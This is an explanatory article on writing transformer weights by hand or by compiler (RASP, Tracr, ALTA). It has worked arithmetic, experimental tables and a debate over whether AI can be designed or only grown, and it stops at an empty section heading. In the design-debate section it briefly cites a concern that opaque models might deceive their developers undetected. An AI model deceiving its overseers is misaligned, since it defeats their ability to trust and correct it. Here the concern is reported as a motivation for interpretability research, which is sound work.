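# Compiling programs into transformer weights by hand, and what it shows about whether neural networks can be designed

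## What it would mean to design a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it computes. The same arrangement of multiplications and additions can translate French with one setting of the weights and play chess with another, though most settings produce noise. Almost every network in use today got its weights from training, in which a computer compares the network's outputs with a large collection of examples and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples well enough. Nobody picks the individual weights, and usually nobody can say afterwards what any one of them is for.

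A few researchers instead start with a procedure they already understand and set the weights so that the network carries it out. Some write the procedure in RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a network, and use a compiler such as Tracr to turn the program into weights. Others work out the weights by hand, and recently some have asked a language model to write them. Most of the resulting networks are small, but they bear on whether people could design AI systems as engineers design bridges or software, knowing what each part does because they put it there.

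### How a transformer computes

Nearly all of this work concerns the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each position in the sequence has its own vector, which may have thousands of entries. The vector's starting value is the token's row in a table called the embedding matrix, usually combined with information about the token's position.

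The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from them and adds the result back. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Because layers add to it rather than overwrite it, the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a shared memory, where one part of the network stores a quantity and a later part retrieves it.

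Each layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) computes on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arithmetic of a head. The head multiplies the residual stream vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for that position. To compute its output at one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every visible position (in a language model, the position itself and all earlier ones). It divides these scores by the square root of the number of entries in the query and applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are positive and sum to one, and the head uses them as weights to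 average the values. A fourth matrix maps that average back into the residual stream.

Suppose the input is "7 , ?" and the head must copy the 7 to the position of the question mark. Suppose also that the residual stream has five entries.

| Token | Digit value | Is a digit | Is a comma | Is a question mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| , | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

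The query is ten times the "is a question mark" entry, the key is the "is a digit" entry, the value is the "digit value" entry, and the output matrix writes into "result". Each of the four matrices holds five numbers, so the head has twenty weights, four of them nonzero. At the question mark the query is 10. The keys are 1, 0 and 0, so the scores are 10, 0 and 0. Softmax turns these into 22,026 / 22,028, or 0.99991, for the first position and about 0.00005 for each of the others. The head therefore writes 0.99991 × 7, or 6.9994, into the "result" entry at the question mark.

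With a factor of one instead of ten, the attention weights would be 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the head would write 4.03. Larger factors bring the head closer to hard attention, which puts weight only on the matching positions, though softmax never quite reaches it. Softmax also makes the head produce an output at every position. At the comma, the query is 0, both visible positions score 0, each gets a weight of one half, and the head writes 3.5 into the comma's result entry. The designer has to make sure that no later part of the network uses that number.

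Each neuron in the MLP takes a weighted sum of the entries at one position, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing negative numbers with zero), and adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the stream. With that function, a neuron that sums two yes-or-no entries (1 or 0) and subtracts 1 computes a logical AND, since it outputs 1 when both are "yes" and 0 otherwise. Ferrando and colleagues relay a description of the MLP as a lookup memory, in which a neuron's input weights detect a pattern and its output weights hold what the neuron adds when the pattern occurs.

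The example so far leaves out normalisation. Modern transformers rescale the stream vector before each block, and a common method, RMSNorm, divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries. With this step added, the copying head delivers a 7 as 2.21 and a 3 as 2.12, because the digit itself makes up most of the vector's size and the division cancels most of the difference. A designer can avoid this by giving each of the ten digits its own yes-or-no entry, which takes nine more entries but makes the vectors for all digits the same size.

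After the last layer, the network normalises once more. The unembedding matrix then turns the vector at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Trained weights and written weights

Training usually means gradient descent. The weights start as random numbers. The training program runs the network on some examples, measures the error, works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this, often millions of times. Here, trained weights are those that gradient descent found on data, and written weights are those that a person, a compiler or a language model set without gradient training, like the twenty numbers in the copying head.

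Gradient descent could also find a copying head, though it would be unlikely to find those twenty numbers. A query weight of 10 with a key weight of 1, for example, produces the same scores as 5 with 2. Ferrando and colleagues describe a much wider freedom. Between two purely linear steps, one can rotate the vector in any way without changing the output, as long as the next step undoes the rotation. All these versions have the same training loss, and only a few of them have entries that a person could label. Neurons are a partial exception because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, which breaks the symmetry and makes single neurons more likely to have a recognizable meaning.

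Someone who writes a network knows its mechanism from the start and can reason about inputs that no one has tried, but they must first have a mechanism in mind. Training a network doesn't require this. The person who trains it learns how it behaves on test examples and may later, with much effort, find out something about its mechanism.

### The hope of designed AI, and the doubts

Chris Olah, who helped found mechanistic interpretability (the study of networks' internal mechanisms), likes to say that generative AI systems are grown more than they are built. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, explains the remark in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis. The mechanisms that produce the system's outputs emerge from these ingredients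 and are poorly understood. Amodei traces many worries about AI to this opacity, including the difficulty of ruling out deception in a system whose developers cannot see how it reaches its outputs.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which another researcher wrote after long exchanges with Olah, expresses the boldest hope that this could change. It describes "deliberate design", in which researchers would improve systems by understanding why they work, instead of trying many techniques and keeping whatever scores well, as they do now. Olah compares this to building bridges. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger one, but once they have seen a structural analysis, they notice when one is missing. Olah also thought that researchers could turn a network back into readable code that was faithful to the original,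 though perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. On this account, the main question is whether design from understanding can beat automated search. If it can, it will also speed up AI progress, a drawback Olah accepted because he expected the benefits to be larger.

Others want to understand networks better but stop short of designing them in full. Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan that would reveal a model's flaws so that developers could treat them with further training, and bets that interpretability will provide it within five to ten years. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* sets out the interpretability company Goodfire's plan to see what a model would learn from each piece of data and choose what it keeps. Goodfire says it does not want to write networks by hand, and cites the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods which exploit more computation win in the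 end. It places its plan in the wide range between accepting whatever algorithm training finds and knowing how to write the program oneself. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) come closest to predicting written networks. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they expect that language models will soon optimise other networks' weights by reasoning about them.

The best-known doubters are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted". In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to the book, they contrast modern AI with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could have fully explained what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing the number would do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a demonstration at the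 research lab Transluce, where a language model gave the wrong answer that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that activity linked to dates and Bible verses was contributing to the answer, and when they suppressed it, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded, then reflected that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. He and Soares guess that interpretability has come between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way it needs to go, and add that reading what happens inside an AI "doesn't automatically let you arrange it to your liking."

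AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* gives a different reason for doubt. It argues that today's models are complex systems with huge numbers of weakly connected components, and that this complexity makes them both powerful and hard to understand. If that is right, a network simple enough to design would not be very useful.

Recent reports from people who study trained networks are mixed. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers the working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are legible building blocks, and that researchers were wrong to blame superposition (storing more variables than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions) for the tangle they saw in an early image model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to fully understand networks'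 mechanisms, has turned towards safety uses that could be useful now or within 18 months. Understanding trained networks matters to design because someone could, in principle, use the description of a mechanism found in one network to write a new one. Networks written by hand are the direct evidence on whether anyone can do this.

### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the case that people could design networks needs four things to be true.

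1. **Existence.** Some setting of the weights, in a network of the kind in question, does the job.
2. **Writing.** Someone can produce such weights from a description of the job, without gradient training.
3. **Cost.** The written network does the job well enough, and at an acceptable price in size, computation and effort.
4. **Combination.** The written network works together with trained parts.

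The combination test, one of the four tests of designability, would be unnecessary if people could write whole AI systems by hand. As long as they cannot, a designed part has to work inside a trained system.

The existence of suitable weights is the easiest condition to meet, but it is not guaranteed. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), who introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers*, cite the classic theorem that a large enough MLP can approximate practically any function as closely as one likes. The theorem does not limit how large the MLP may need to be. They also point out that a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot repeat an operation as many times as the input requires. Suitable weights may therefore exist for a deep network but not for a shallow one.

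Weights that perform a task can exist even when nobody knows how to write them by hand. For example, anyone with enough labelled images can train a small network to recognise handwritten digits. But a 28-by-28 image reaches the network as 784 brightness values, and nobody can state a rule over those values that separates the 4s from the 9s as reliably as the trained network does. People can recognise a 4 without knowing how they do it. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) states more generally that most of the tasks for which people train networks have no program to compile. Similarly, Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model or a translation system in their own language, RASP, because no programming language could express one.

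Being able to write a network's weights by hand does not mean the network will be a practical size. Suppose the network must multiply two three-digit numbers, and the stream has a yes-or-no entry for each of the 1,000 possible values of each number. The AND neuron described above can be used to build a lookup table, with one neuron for every pair of numbers, which fires when both match and writes their product into a result entry. These weights are easy to write, and with normalisation left out every answer is correct. But there are a million pairs, and each neuron has about 2,000 input weights and as many output weights, so the table takes some four billion weights, nearly all of them zero. For six-digit numbers it would need a trillion neurons. A better design would multiply digit by digit, as children do at school, which takes far fewer neurons but more layers, because each carry depends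 on the one before. The size of the lookup table therefore does not show that every hand-written design would be too large.

A hand-written part can also be efficient and correct by itself and still fail the combination test. The copying head fails after one change to its surroundings, the addition of a sixth entry to the stream, which the head's weights ignore. The normalisation stays in place. While the sixth entry is zero, the head puts more than 99.9 per cent of its attention on the 7 and writes 2.42. If a trained layer adds 100 to that entry at the position of the 7 as part of an unrelated computation, the root mean square there rises from 2.9 to 40.9, and normalisation shrinks the other entries accordingly. The head's attention on the 7 falls to 48 per cent, and it writes 0.08. Trained parts avoid this problem because they adapt to each other during training, a process that Goodfire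 lists among the hardest things for interpretability to follow. The designer could enlarge the copying head's weights to compensate, but would first need to know how large the other entries get, which a description of the copying task does not include.

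## From a RASP program to a set of weights: Tracr

The copying head took twenty numbers, few enough to choose by hand. A procedure with several steps takes many more, and every step has to use the same entry of the residual stream for the same quantity. Early programmers had similar trouble with machine instructions and solved it with compilers, which translate code that people can read into code that a machine can run. Tracr is a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights.

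### The parts of RASP

Weiss and colleagues designed RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) to give transformers an abstract model that people could reason about. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one token at a time, already had such a model in the finite state machine. For an input of *n* tokens, a RASP program handles only sequences of *n* values, one for each position, and *n* by *n* tables of true-or-false entries, one for each pair of positions. These limits stop a programmer from writing a step that a transformer cannot carry out.

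The objects in a RASP program are functions of the input. A function that returns a sequence is called an s-op (short for sequence operator), and one that returns a table is called a selector. The language has six main parts.

- `tokens` returns the input itself. On "hello" it gives h, e, l, l, o.
- `indices` returns the position numbers, starting from zero. On "hello" it gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.
- An elementwise operation applies the same function separately at every position. On "hello", `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and `tokens == "l"` gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, with 1 for true.
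- `select(keys, queries, condition)` returns a selector with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. An entry is true if the condition holds between that key and that query.
- `aggregate(selector, values)` gives each position the average of the values at the positions that its row selects. If the row selects only one position, the value passes through unchanged, so it can be a letter. If the row selects none, the result is a default value, normally zero.
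- `selector_width(selector)` counts the true entries in each row. With `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` on "hello" it gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, the number of times each letter occurs.

Elementwise operations in RASP correspond to MLPs, a selector to a head's attention pattern, and `aggregate` to the head's averaging of values according to that pattern. RASP idealises attention by using hard attention, which puts equal weight on every selected position.

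The following program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens up to and including that position that are "x".

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x a c x, the first line gives the flags 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line makes each position select itself and every earlier position, and the third averages the flags at the selected positions.

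| Position | Positions selected | Flags there | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (x) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (a) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 (c) | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 (x) | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

Heads compute averages, so the result is a fraction. To get a count, a programmer multiplies the fraction by the number of positions so far, `indices + 1`, in another elementwise step.

### What a program predicts about trained networks

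A RASP program roughly determines how large a transformer must be to run it. Every `aggregate` needs an attention head, and the head must be in a later layer than anything it depends on. For example, a program that reverses its input fills each position with the token from position `length - indices - 1`, so it must compute the length first. One head does this by averaging, at every position, a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. The average is one divided by the length, and an elementwise step inverts it. A second head in a later layer then copies the right token, so the program needs two layers with one head each.

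Weiss and colleagues tested such predictions by training transformers of the predicted sizes from scratch. For each task they trained four networks on 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens, then tested them on 1,000 new ones. In the histogram task, the network must count how often each token occurs in the input. In the double histogram task, it must count, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as that one. In the "most frequent" task, it must list the distinct tokens in order of frequency. In the Dyck tasks, it must label each prefix of a bracket sequence as balanced, still possible to balance, or impossible to balance. Dyck-1 has one type of bracket and Dyck-2 has two, which must nest properly.

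They then trained smaller networks to see whether the predicted size was more than the task needed. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Predicted layers | Predicted heads per layer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads | One head fewer | At predicted size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2 | 1 | 23.1 | 41.2 | – | 99.9 |
| Histogram | 1 | 2 | – | – | 91.9 | 99.9 |
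| Double histogram | 2 | 2 | 40.5 | 83.5 | 73.5 | 99.0 |
| Sort | 2 | 1 | 99.0 | 99.9 | – | 99.8 |
| Most frequent | 3 | 2 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 93.9 |
| Dyck-1 | 2 | 1 | 96.9 | 96.4 | – | 99.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 3 | 1 | 98.8 | 94.1 | – | 99.7 |

The predicted sizes were enough for nearly every task. The weakest result was on the most-frequent task, where the best of the four networks reached 96.0 per cent. The Dyck-2 prediction assumes an extra operation that picks the best-scoring of the selected positions, and without it RASP needs four layers.

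Sorting is the main exception to the drop in accuracy at smaller sizes, because removing a layer hardly affects it. Weiss and colleagues found that attention in the one-layer networks was spread almost evenly over the input. Their explanation is that the network counts how often each token occurs, and each position then uses the counts to compute which token belongs there. This works because the alphabet had only 100 symbols, whereas the RASP program compares tokens with each other and would work for an alphabet of any size. So a program gives an upper limit on the size a task needs, and a smaller network may be possible if it uses a feature of the data that the programmer ignored. The drops in accuracy are weaker evidence that a task needs the larger size, because a good smaller network may exist that gradient descent did not find in these runs.

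Some of the trained networks learned the same method as the RASP program. When the input began with a special marker, a single head learned the histogram task, and its attention matched the program's selector. On the reversing task, the second-layer head matched the program exactly, but the first-layer head favoured the last position instead of attending evenly to all positions to compute the length.

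For three of the harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues also tried to make the network follow the program's method by penalising any difference between the network's attention and the program's selectors. The resulting networks learned similar attention patterns and scored 99.9 per cent on the double histogram, 99.0 on sorting and 99.9 on the most-frequent task. The best unguided network scored 96.0 on the most-frequent task, but the guided one trained for 250 passes over the data instead of 100, so the guidance may not account for all of the improvement.

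These results bear on the first condition for design, that suitable weights exist, because training found weights that do each task in a transformer of about the size predicted from the program. Weiss and colleagues did not write any weights by hand, which would have meant working out an MLP for every elementwise operation.

### Compiling the example

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. They built it to test interpretability tools on networks whose mechanism researchers already know, not to make useful models. Tracr uses an intermediate language called Craft, which they compare to assembly language. Craft gives every row and column of a matrix a name, such as `tokens:x`, so the compiler can work with labelled quantities and convert them to plain arrays of numbers at the end.

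Compilation takes six steps. The example below uses a vocabulary of four letters (a, b, c and x) and inputs of up to five tokens, as Lindner and colleagues do.

The compiler first traces the program into a graph that records which results each operation needs before it can run. In this graph, `tokens` leads to `is_x`, `indices` leads to `prevs`, and `is_x` and `prevs` both lead to `frac_prevs`.

Next, the compiler lists the values that each variable could take. It can do this because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite and every operation is deterministic. Here `tokens` has four possible letters, `indices` runs from 0 to 4, `is_x` is 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` is one of eleven fractions with denominators up to five. The list includes every value that occurs in practice and may include some that never do.

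The list matters because Tracr gives a categorical variable one dimension of the residual stream for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds the number itself. Variables are categorical unless the programmer marks them otherwise. DeepMind's library version of this program marks `is_x` and `frac_prevs` as numerical, which is necessary because the head will average the flags. With separate "yes" and "no" dimensions, averaging one x and one a would give a half in each, which is not the code for any value.

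The stream also needs a few entries that do not appear in the program. One is for the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that starts every input to a Tracr network, and another is for the padding token that fills up short inputs. A third, called `one`, holds the constant 1.

| Variable | What it stores | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | a, b, c, x, BOS, padding | 6 |
| `indices` | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
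| `one` | the constant 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` | a number | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | a number | 1 |
| Total | | 14 |

Lindner and colleagues report the same total of 14, of which 12 hold the input and two hold the variables that the program computes.

In the third step, the compiler turns each operation into weights separately. `is_x` becomes an MLP that needs only one neuron, with an input weight of 1 on `tokens:x`, zero on everything else, and an output weight of 1 into `is_x`. Other elementwise operations take more neurons. An operation on one categorical variable becomes a lookup table, and an operation on two becomes a lookup table over all pairs of values, like the multiplication table described earlier. For an operation on a number, the MLP first finds which of several narrow ranges the number falls in, then writes the output for that range. The compiler can use the values listed in step two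 to place the ranges around the numbers that might occur.

`prevs` and `frac_prevs` together become an attention head. Its scores come from a table with a row for each possible query and a column for each possible key. The compiler writes a 1 where the condition holds and a 0 where it doesn't, adds a column for the BOS token, and multiplies the whole table by 100.

| Index of the query position | BOS | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
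|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At the letter a in x a c x, the index is 1. The entry `indices:1` therefore holds a 1, the other index entries hold 0, and multiplying by the table picks out the second row. Each key likewise picks out one column, and the score is the number where the row and column cross. Tracr allows only categorical variables in selectors because, with one dimension for each value, a table can express any condition between a key and a query. If each index were a single number, the head could do little more than multiply the two numbers, and a product cannot give the same score to every earlier position.

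At the `a`, the attention scores are 50 for BOS, 100 for the first `x`, 100 for the `a` itself, and 0 for the `c` and the second `x`. Softmax gives the first `x` and the `a` a weight of about one half each, BOS about 10⁻²², and the other two tokens even less. The head's value matrix reads `is_x`, which is 1 for the first `x` and 0 for the `a`, and its output matrix writes the average, 1/2, into `frac_prevs`.

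In this program the BOS column makes no difference for the letters, because every letter selects at least itself. It matters if the condition changes from ≤ to <, because the first letter then has no earlier token to select. RASP returns the default of zero in that case, but a real head has to put its attention somewhere, which is why the copying head wrote 3.5 at the comma. Without a BOS token, all four scores would be 0, and the head would average the flags of the whole input and write 1/2. With it, the BOS score of 50 far exceeds the zeros, and the head reads the flag at BOS, which is 0. The value 50 is halfway between the scores of a selected position and an unselected one, so BOS receives the attention only if no letter is selected.

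The fourth step assigns each piece to a layer. The compiler finds the longest chain of operations leading to each piece, and places the piece after everything that it depends on. `is_x` comes first and `frac_prevs` second. A transformer layer has its attention heads before its MLP, though, so the MLP for `is_x` goes into the first layer and the head has to wait for the second. The attention part of the first layer and the MLP of the second do nothing. (Lindner and colleagues count the attention and MLP parts separately, and so describe the network as having four layers, two of them idle.)

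In the fifth step, the compiler lays out the residual stream, giving each variable its own dimensions for the whole depth of the network. In the sixth, it converts the labelled tables into ordinary weight matrices. It splits the score table into a query matrix and a key matrix, and the value-to-output table into a value matrix and an output matrix. Before this split, the working parts of the example contain nineteen nonzero numbers: two in the MLP, sixteen in the score table and one that connects `is_x` to `frac_prevs`.

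On the input x a c x, the relevant entries of the stream then look like this.

| | BOS | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `tokens:x`, from the embedding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `is_x`, after the first layer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, after the second layer | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The outputs agree with the RASP program. In the table, the rows for `tokens:x` and `is_x` are identical, so a person setting the weights by hand would let the head read `tokens:x` directly and save a layer. Tracr doesn't take this shortcut because it translates each operation separately. Lindner and colleagues say its method of placing layers is correct but sometimes makes the model larger than necessary. They later used gradient descent to compress this network's 14 dimensions into six.

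Tracr's networks also leave out normalisation. Putting the root-mean-square normalisation described earlier in front of each attention and MLP part, with the weights unchanged, gives outputs of 2.86, 0, 0 and 0 instead of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The first output is too large because normalisation scales up the flag. The other outputs are 0 because the stream at an x holds one more nonzero entry, the flag, than at an a or a c, so normalisation leaves the x with a smaller index entry. For the query at the a, the first x now scores 292 and the a scores 467, when they should be equal. The exponential in the softmax then gives the x practically no weight, so the head averages only the flags of letters that are not x, which are 0.

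### Counting, sorting and matching brackets

Lindner and colleagues compiled a program for every task that Weiss and colleagues describe, though they had to rewrite a few of the programs. DeepMind's library includes programs that find the length of the input, reverse the input, count tokens, sort by value or by frequency, detect a given pattern such as "abc", and check brackets.

Several of these rely on `selector_width`, which Tracr compiles into one attention head and one MLP. Suppose the task is to count how often each letter of x a c x occurs. The head gives the BOS token the same score as the matching letters, so they all get equal shares of the attention. It averages a value that is 1 at BOS and 0 everywhere else. At an x there are two matches, so BOS gets a third of the attention and the head writes 1/3. In general it writes 1/(1 + *w*) for *w* matches. The MLP takes the reciprocal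 and subtracts one. On x a c x the head writes 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and the MLP turns these into 2, 1, 1, 2. With inputs of up to five tokens only six fractions are possible, so the function is easy for an MLP to store.

Sorting then takes two lines.

```
rank = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, <))
sorted = aggregate(select(rank, indices, ==), tokens)
```

The first line counts, for each number, how many others are smaller. On 3 5 4 2 it gives 1, 3, 2, 0, which are the numbers' positions in sorted order, counting from 0. In the second line, each position selects the number whose rank equals the position's index, so the output is 2 3 4 5. The listing printed in *Tracr* has ≤ in the first line, which would include each number in its own count and move it one place too far. The code in DeepMind's library has <. The compiled network uses one head and an MLP to compute the ranks and a second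 head to move the numbers. For numbers from 1 to 5 and inputs of up to five tokens, its residual stream has 25 dimensions.

This version fails if a number occurs twice, because both copies get the same rank. Weiss and colleagues break the tie with a more complicated selector that Tracr cannot compile. DeepMind's sorting program instead adds a small fraction of each token's index to its sorting key. With a maximum length of five, the input 2 4 1 2 gets the distinct keys 2.0, 4.2, 1.4 and 2.6, and the network outputs 1 2 2 4.

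The bracket checker reuses the running example to compute the fractions of opening and closing brackets so far, then subtracts the second from the first. On "())(" the differences are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. A sequence is balanced if the difference never falls below zero and ends at zero, so the program rejects this one because the third difference is negative. The checker needs no more layers than the original program, because the same layer computes both fractions in parallel and the previously idle second MLP does the subtraction.

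With several types of bracket, the program runs the same check on each type separately. It therefore accepts "({)}", in which each type balances but the brackets cross. Lindner and colleagues present the program as a checker for Dyck-*n*, the usual name for properly nested brackets of *n* types, but in DeepMind's library it has the more accurate name `shuffle_dyck`. Weiss and colleagues have a RASP program for proper nesting, which pairs each closing bracket with the opening bracket at the same depth.

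Researchers still write RASP programs when they need a network whose mechanism they know. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a method for telling whether two networks run the same algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. To test it, they wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and turned them into transformers. Four of the programs sort the list and inspect the result, and two count duplicates. For each program, they generated 100 variants that kept the same algorithm but had different architectures and weights. Their measure of agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and the counting programs. They could check these scores against the programs they had written, whereas with trained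 networks they would not have known the correct answers.

### What Tracr does not allow

Some of the restrictions follow from the way the compiler works. It needs the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance because it gives every token and every index its own dimension. The example network has no entry for a sixth position, so a longer input needs a new, larger network. A head can average numerical variables, but it can move a categorical variable only if it attends to at most one position at a time, as in the second step of sorting.

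RASP lets every position read from the whole input, and so do the networks in *Tracr*. The fraction program looks only backwards because its second line imposes that limit. Tracr has a setting that limits every head in this way, as in language models, but some programs stop working under it. The length program fails, for example, because the first position cannot read the tokens that follow, so it cannot count them.

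The restriction on combining selectors is more fundamental. In RASP, programmers can join two selectors with "and" or "or", for example to select every position that holds a smaller token or has an earlier index. A single head could handle "and" by adding the two score tables, so that a position meeting both conditions scores 2 and any other position scores at most 1. Once the compiler multiplies these scores by 100 and gives BOS a score of 150, only positions that meet both conditions receive attention.

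The same sum does not work for "or". Suppose one position meets both conditions and two others meet one each. RASP selects all three equally, but the head scores the first at 200 and the others at 100, so softmax gives nearly all the attention to the first. Lindner and colleagues prove that when the two selectors use separate variables, no other table over those variables does better, outside some special cases.

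The programmer can get round this by defining a new variable that holds a pair, such as a token and its index, and writing one selector over the pairs, with "or" inside the condition. Every possible pair then needs its own dimension, so five tokens and five indices take 25 dimensions. Lindner and colleagues did not make the compiler do this automatically, because it takes so many dimensions and would add MLPs that the programmer had not asked for. Tracr accepts "and" and "or" between selectors only in simple cases where both compare the same variables.

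RASP also cannot express uncertainty. A RASP program returns one value at each position, whereas a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Many of the mechanisms that researchers have found in trained models only make certain tokens somewhat more or less likely. Lindner and colleagues think RASP could be extended to cover such mechanisms. Even so, they expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model with Tracr, and they advise treating success on compiled networks as a "minimum bar" for an interpretability tool.

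## Loops and whole computers written into weights

A RASP program compiles to a fixed stack of layers, so a programmer cannot repeat a step until some condition holds. Some tasks don't need repetition. To decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, one head can count the ones and an MLP can look up whether the count is odd. Other procedures must run for as long as the input requires. A Sudoku solver that tries digits and undoes the wrong ones may need a few hundred attempts for one puzzle and many thousands for another, and nobody can tell which in advance.

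A designer can get repetition by sending the residual stream through the same layers repeatedly until the work is finished, as a Universal Transformer does. The designer can instead use the loop that every language model already has, in which the model generates one token, adds it to its input and runs again. Each new token can record one step of a computation, and the model can attend to that token when it generates later ones.

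### ALTA: the same layers, many times

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) built ALTA, a programming language and compiler for transformers that reuse their layers.

- **Variables.** Every position holds a value for each variable. The starting value depends on the token, on the position's index, or on neither. As in Tracr, a categorical variable gets one dimension of the residual stream for each possible value.
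- **Attention heads.** The programmer names a query variable, a key variable and a value variable. Each position selects the positions whose key equals its own query, and the head copies their value into a new variable.
- **Transition rules.** These describe the MLP. A rule lists some conditions on the variables and gives one variable a new value if all of them hold. A variable keeps its value if no rule applies to it.

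Their parity program computes whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones by processing the string one position at a time. Each position has a variable `parity`, which starts as that position's bit, and a variable `done`, which starts as 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. Two more variables hold the position's index and the index of its left neighbour. Two heads use these indices to fetch the neighbour's `parity` and `done`. The MLP then does the following at every position.

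```
if done is 0 and the left neighbour's done is 1:
    flip parity if the left neighbour's parity is 1
    set done to 1
```

On the input 1 0 1, the variables change like this.

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At the start | parity 1, done 1 | parity 0, done 0 | parity 1, done 0 |
| After one pass | parity 1, done 1 | parity 1, done 1 | parity 1, done 0 |
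| After two passes | parity 1, done 1 | parity 1, done 1 | parity 0, done 1 |

In the first pass, only position 1 has a finished neighbour. That neighbour's parity is 1, so position 1 flips its own parity from 0 to 1. In the second pass, position 2 flips from 1 to 0. Now `done` is 1 everywhere and the network halts. The last position holds 0, because 1 0 1 has an even number of ones. An input of *N* bits takes *N* − 1 passes through the same weights.

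The compiler gives each rule one neuron. One rule here sets `parity` to 1 if `done` is 0, the neighbour's `done` is 1, the neighbour's `parity` is 1 and the position's own `parity` is 0. Its neuron is a larger version of the AND neuron from the first section, with four conditions instead of two. Other rules clear the two heads' outputs after each pass so that old values do not mix with new ones.

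The program needs a dimension for every index, so it has a maximum input length, as Tracr's networks do. Shaw and colleagues wrote another version in which the heads attend one place to the left. It has seven rules and works for inputs of any length if the network can make enough passes. Their addition program works on the same principle and needs *N* + 2 passes for numbers of up to *N* digits. The compiled network made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 50 digits.

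Rules also need far fewer neurons than lookup tables. Checking whether a five-letter string is one of 1,000 known words takes 26⁵ neurons, almost twelve million, with a lookup table like Tracr's, but only 1,000 with one rule per word. Shaw and colleagues used rules to solve SCAN, a set of tasks that turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Their program first parses the command into a tree and then reads the actions off the tree. Its variables could take more than 10⁶⁰ combinations of values, yet the compiled MLP has fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions, and the network gets every SCAN example right. The drawback is depth, since the longest examples need up to 512 passes. Transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained on SCAN in the usual way, with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers, did not learn a procedure that generalised like this.

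ALTA shares several of Tracr's limits. It handles numbers poorly, cannot give probabilities as output and leaves out normalisation.

### A transformer as a processor

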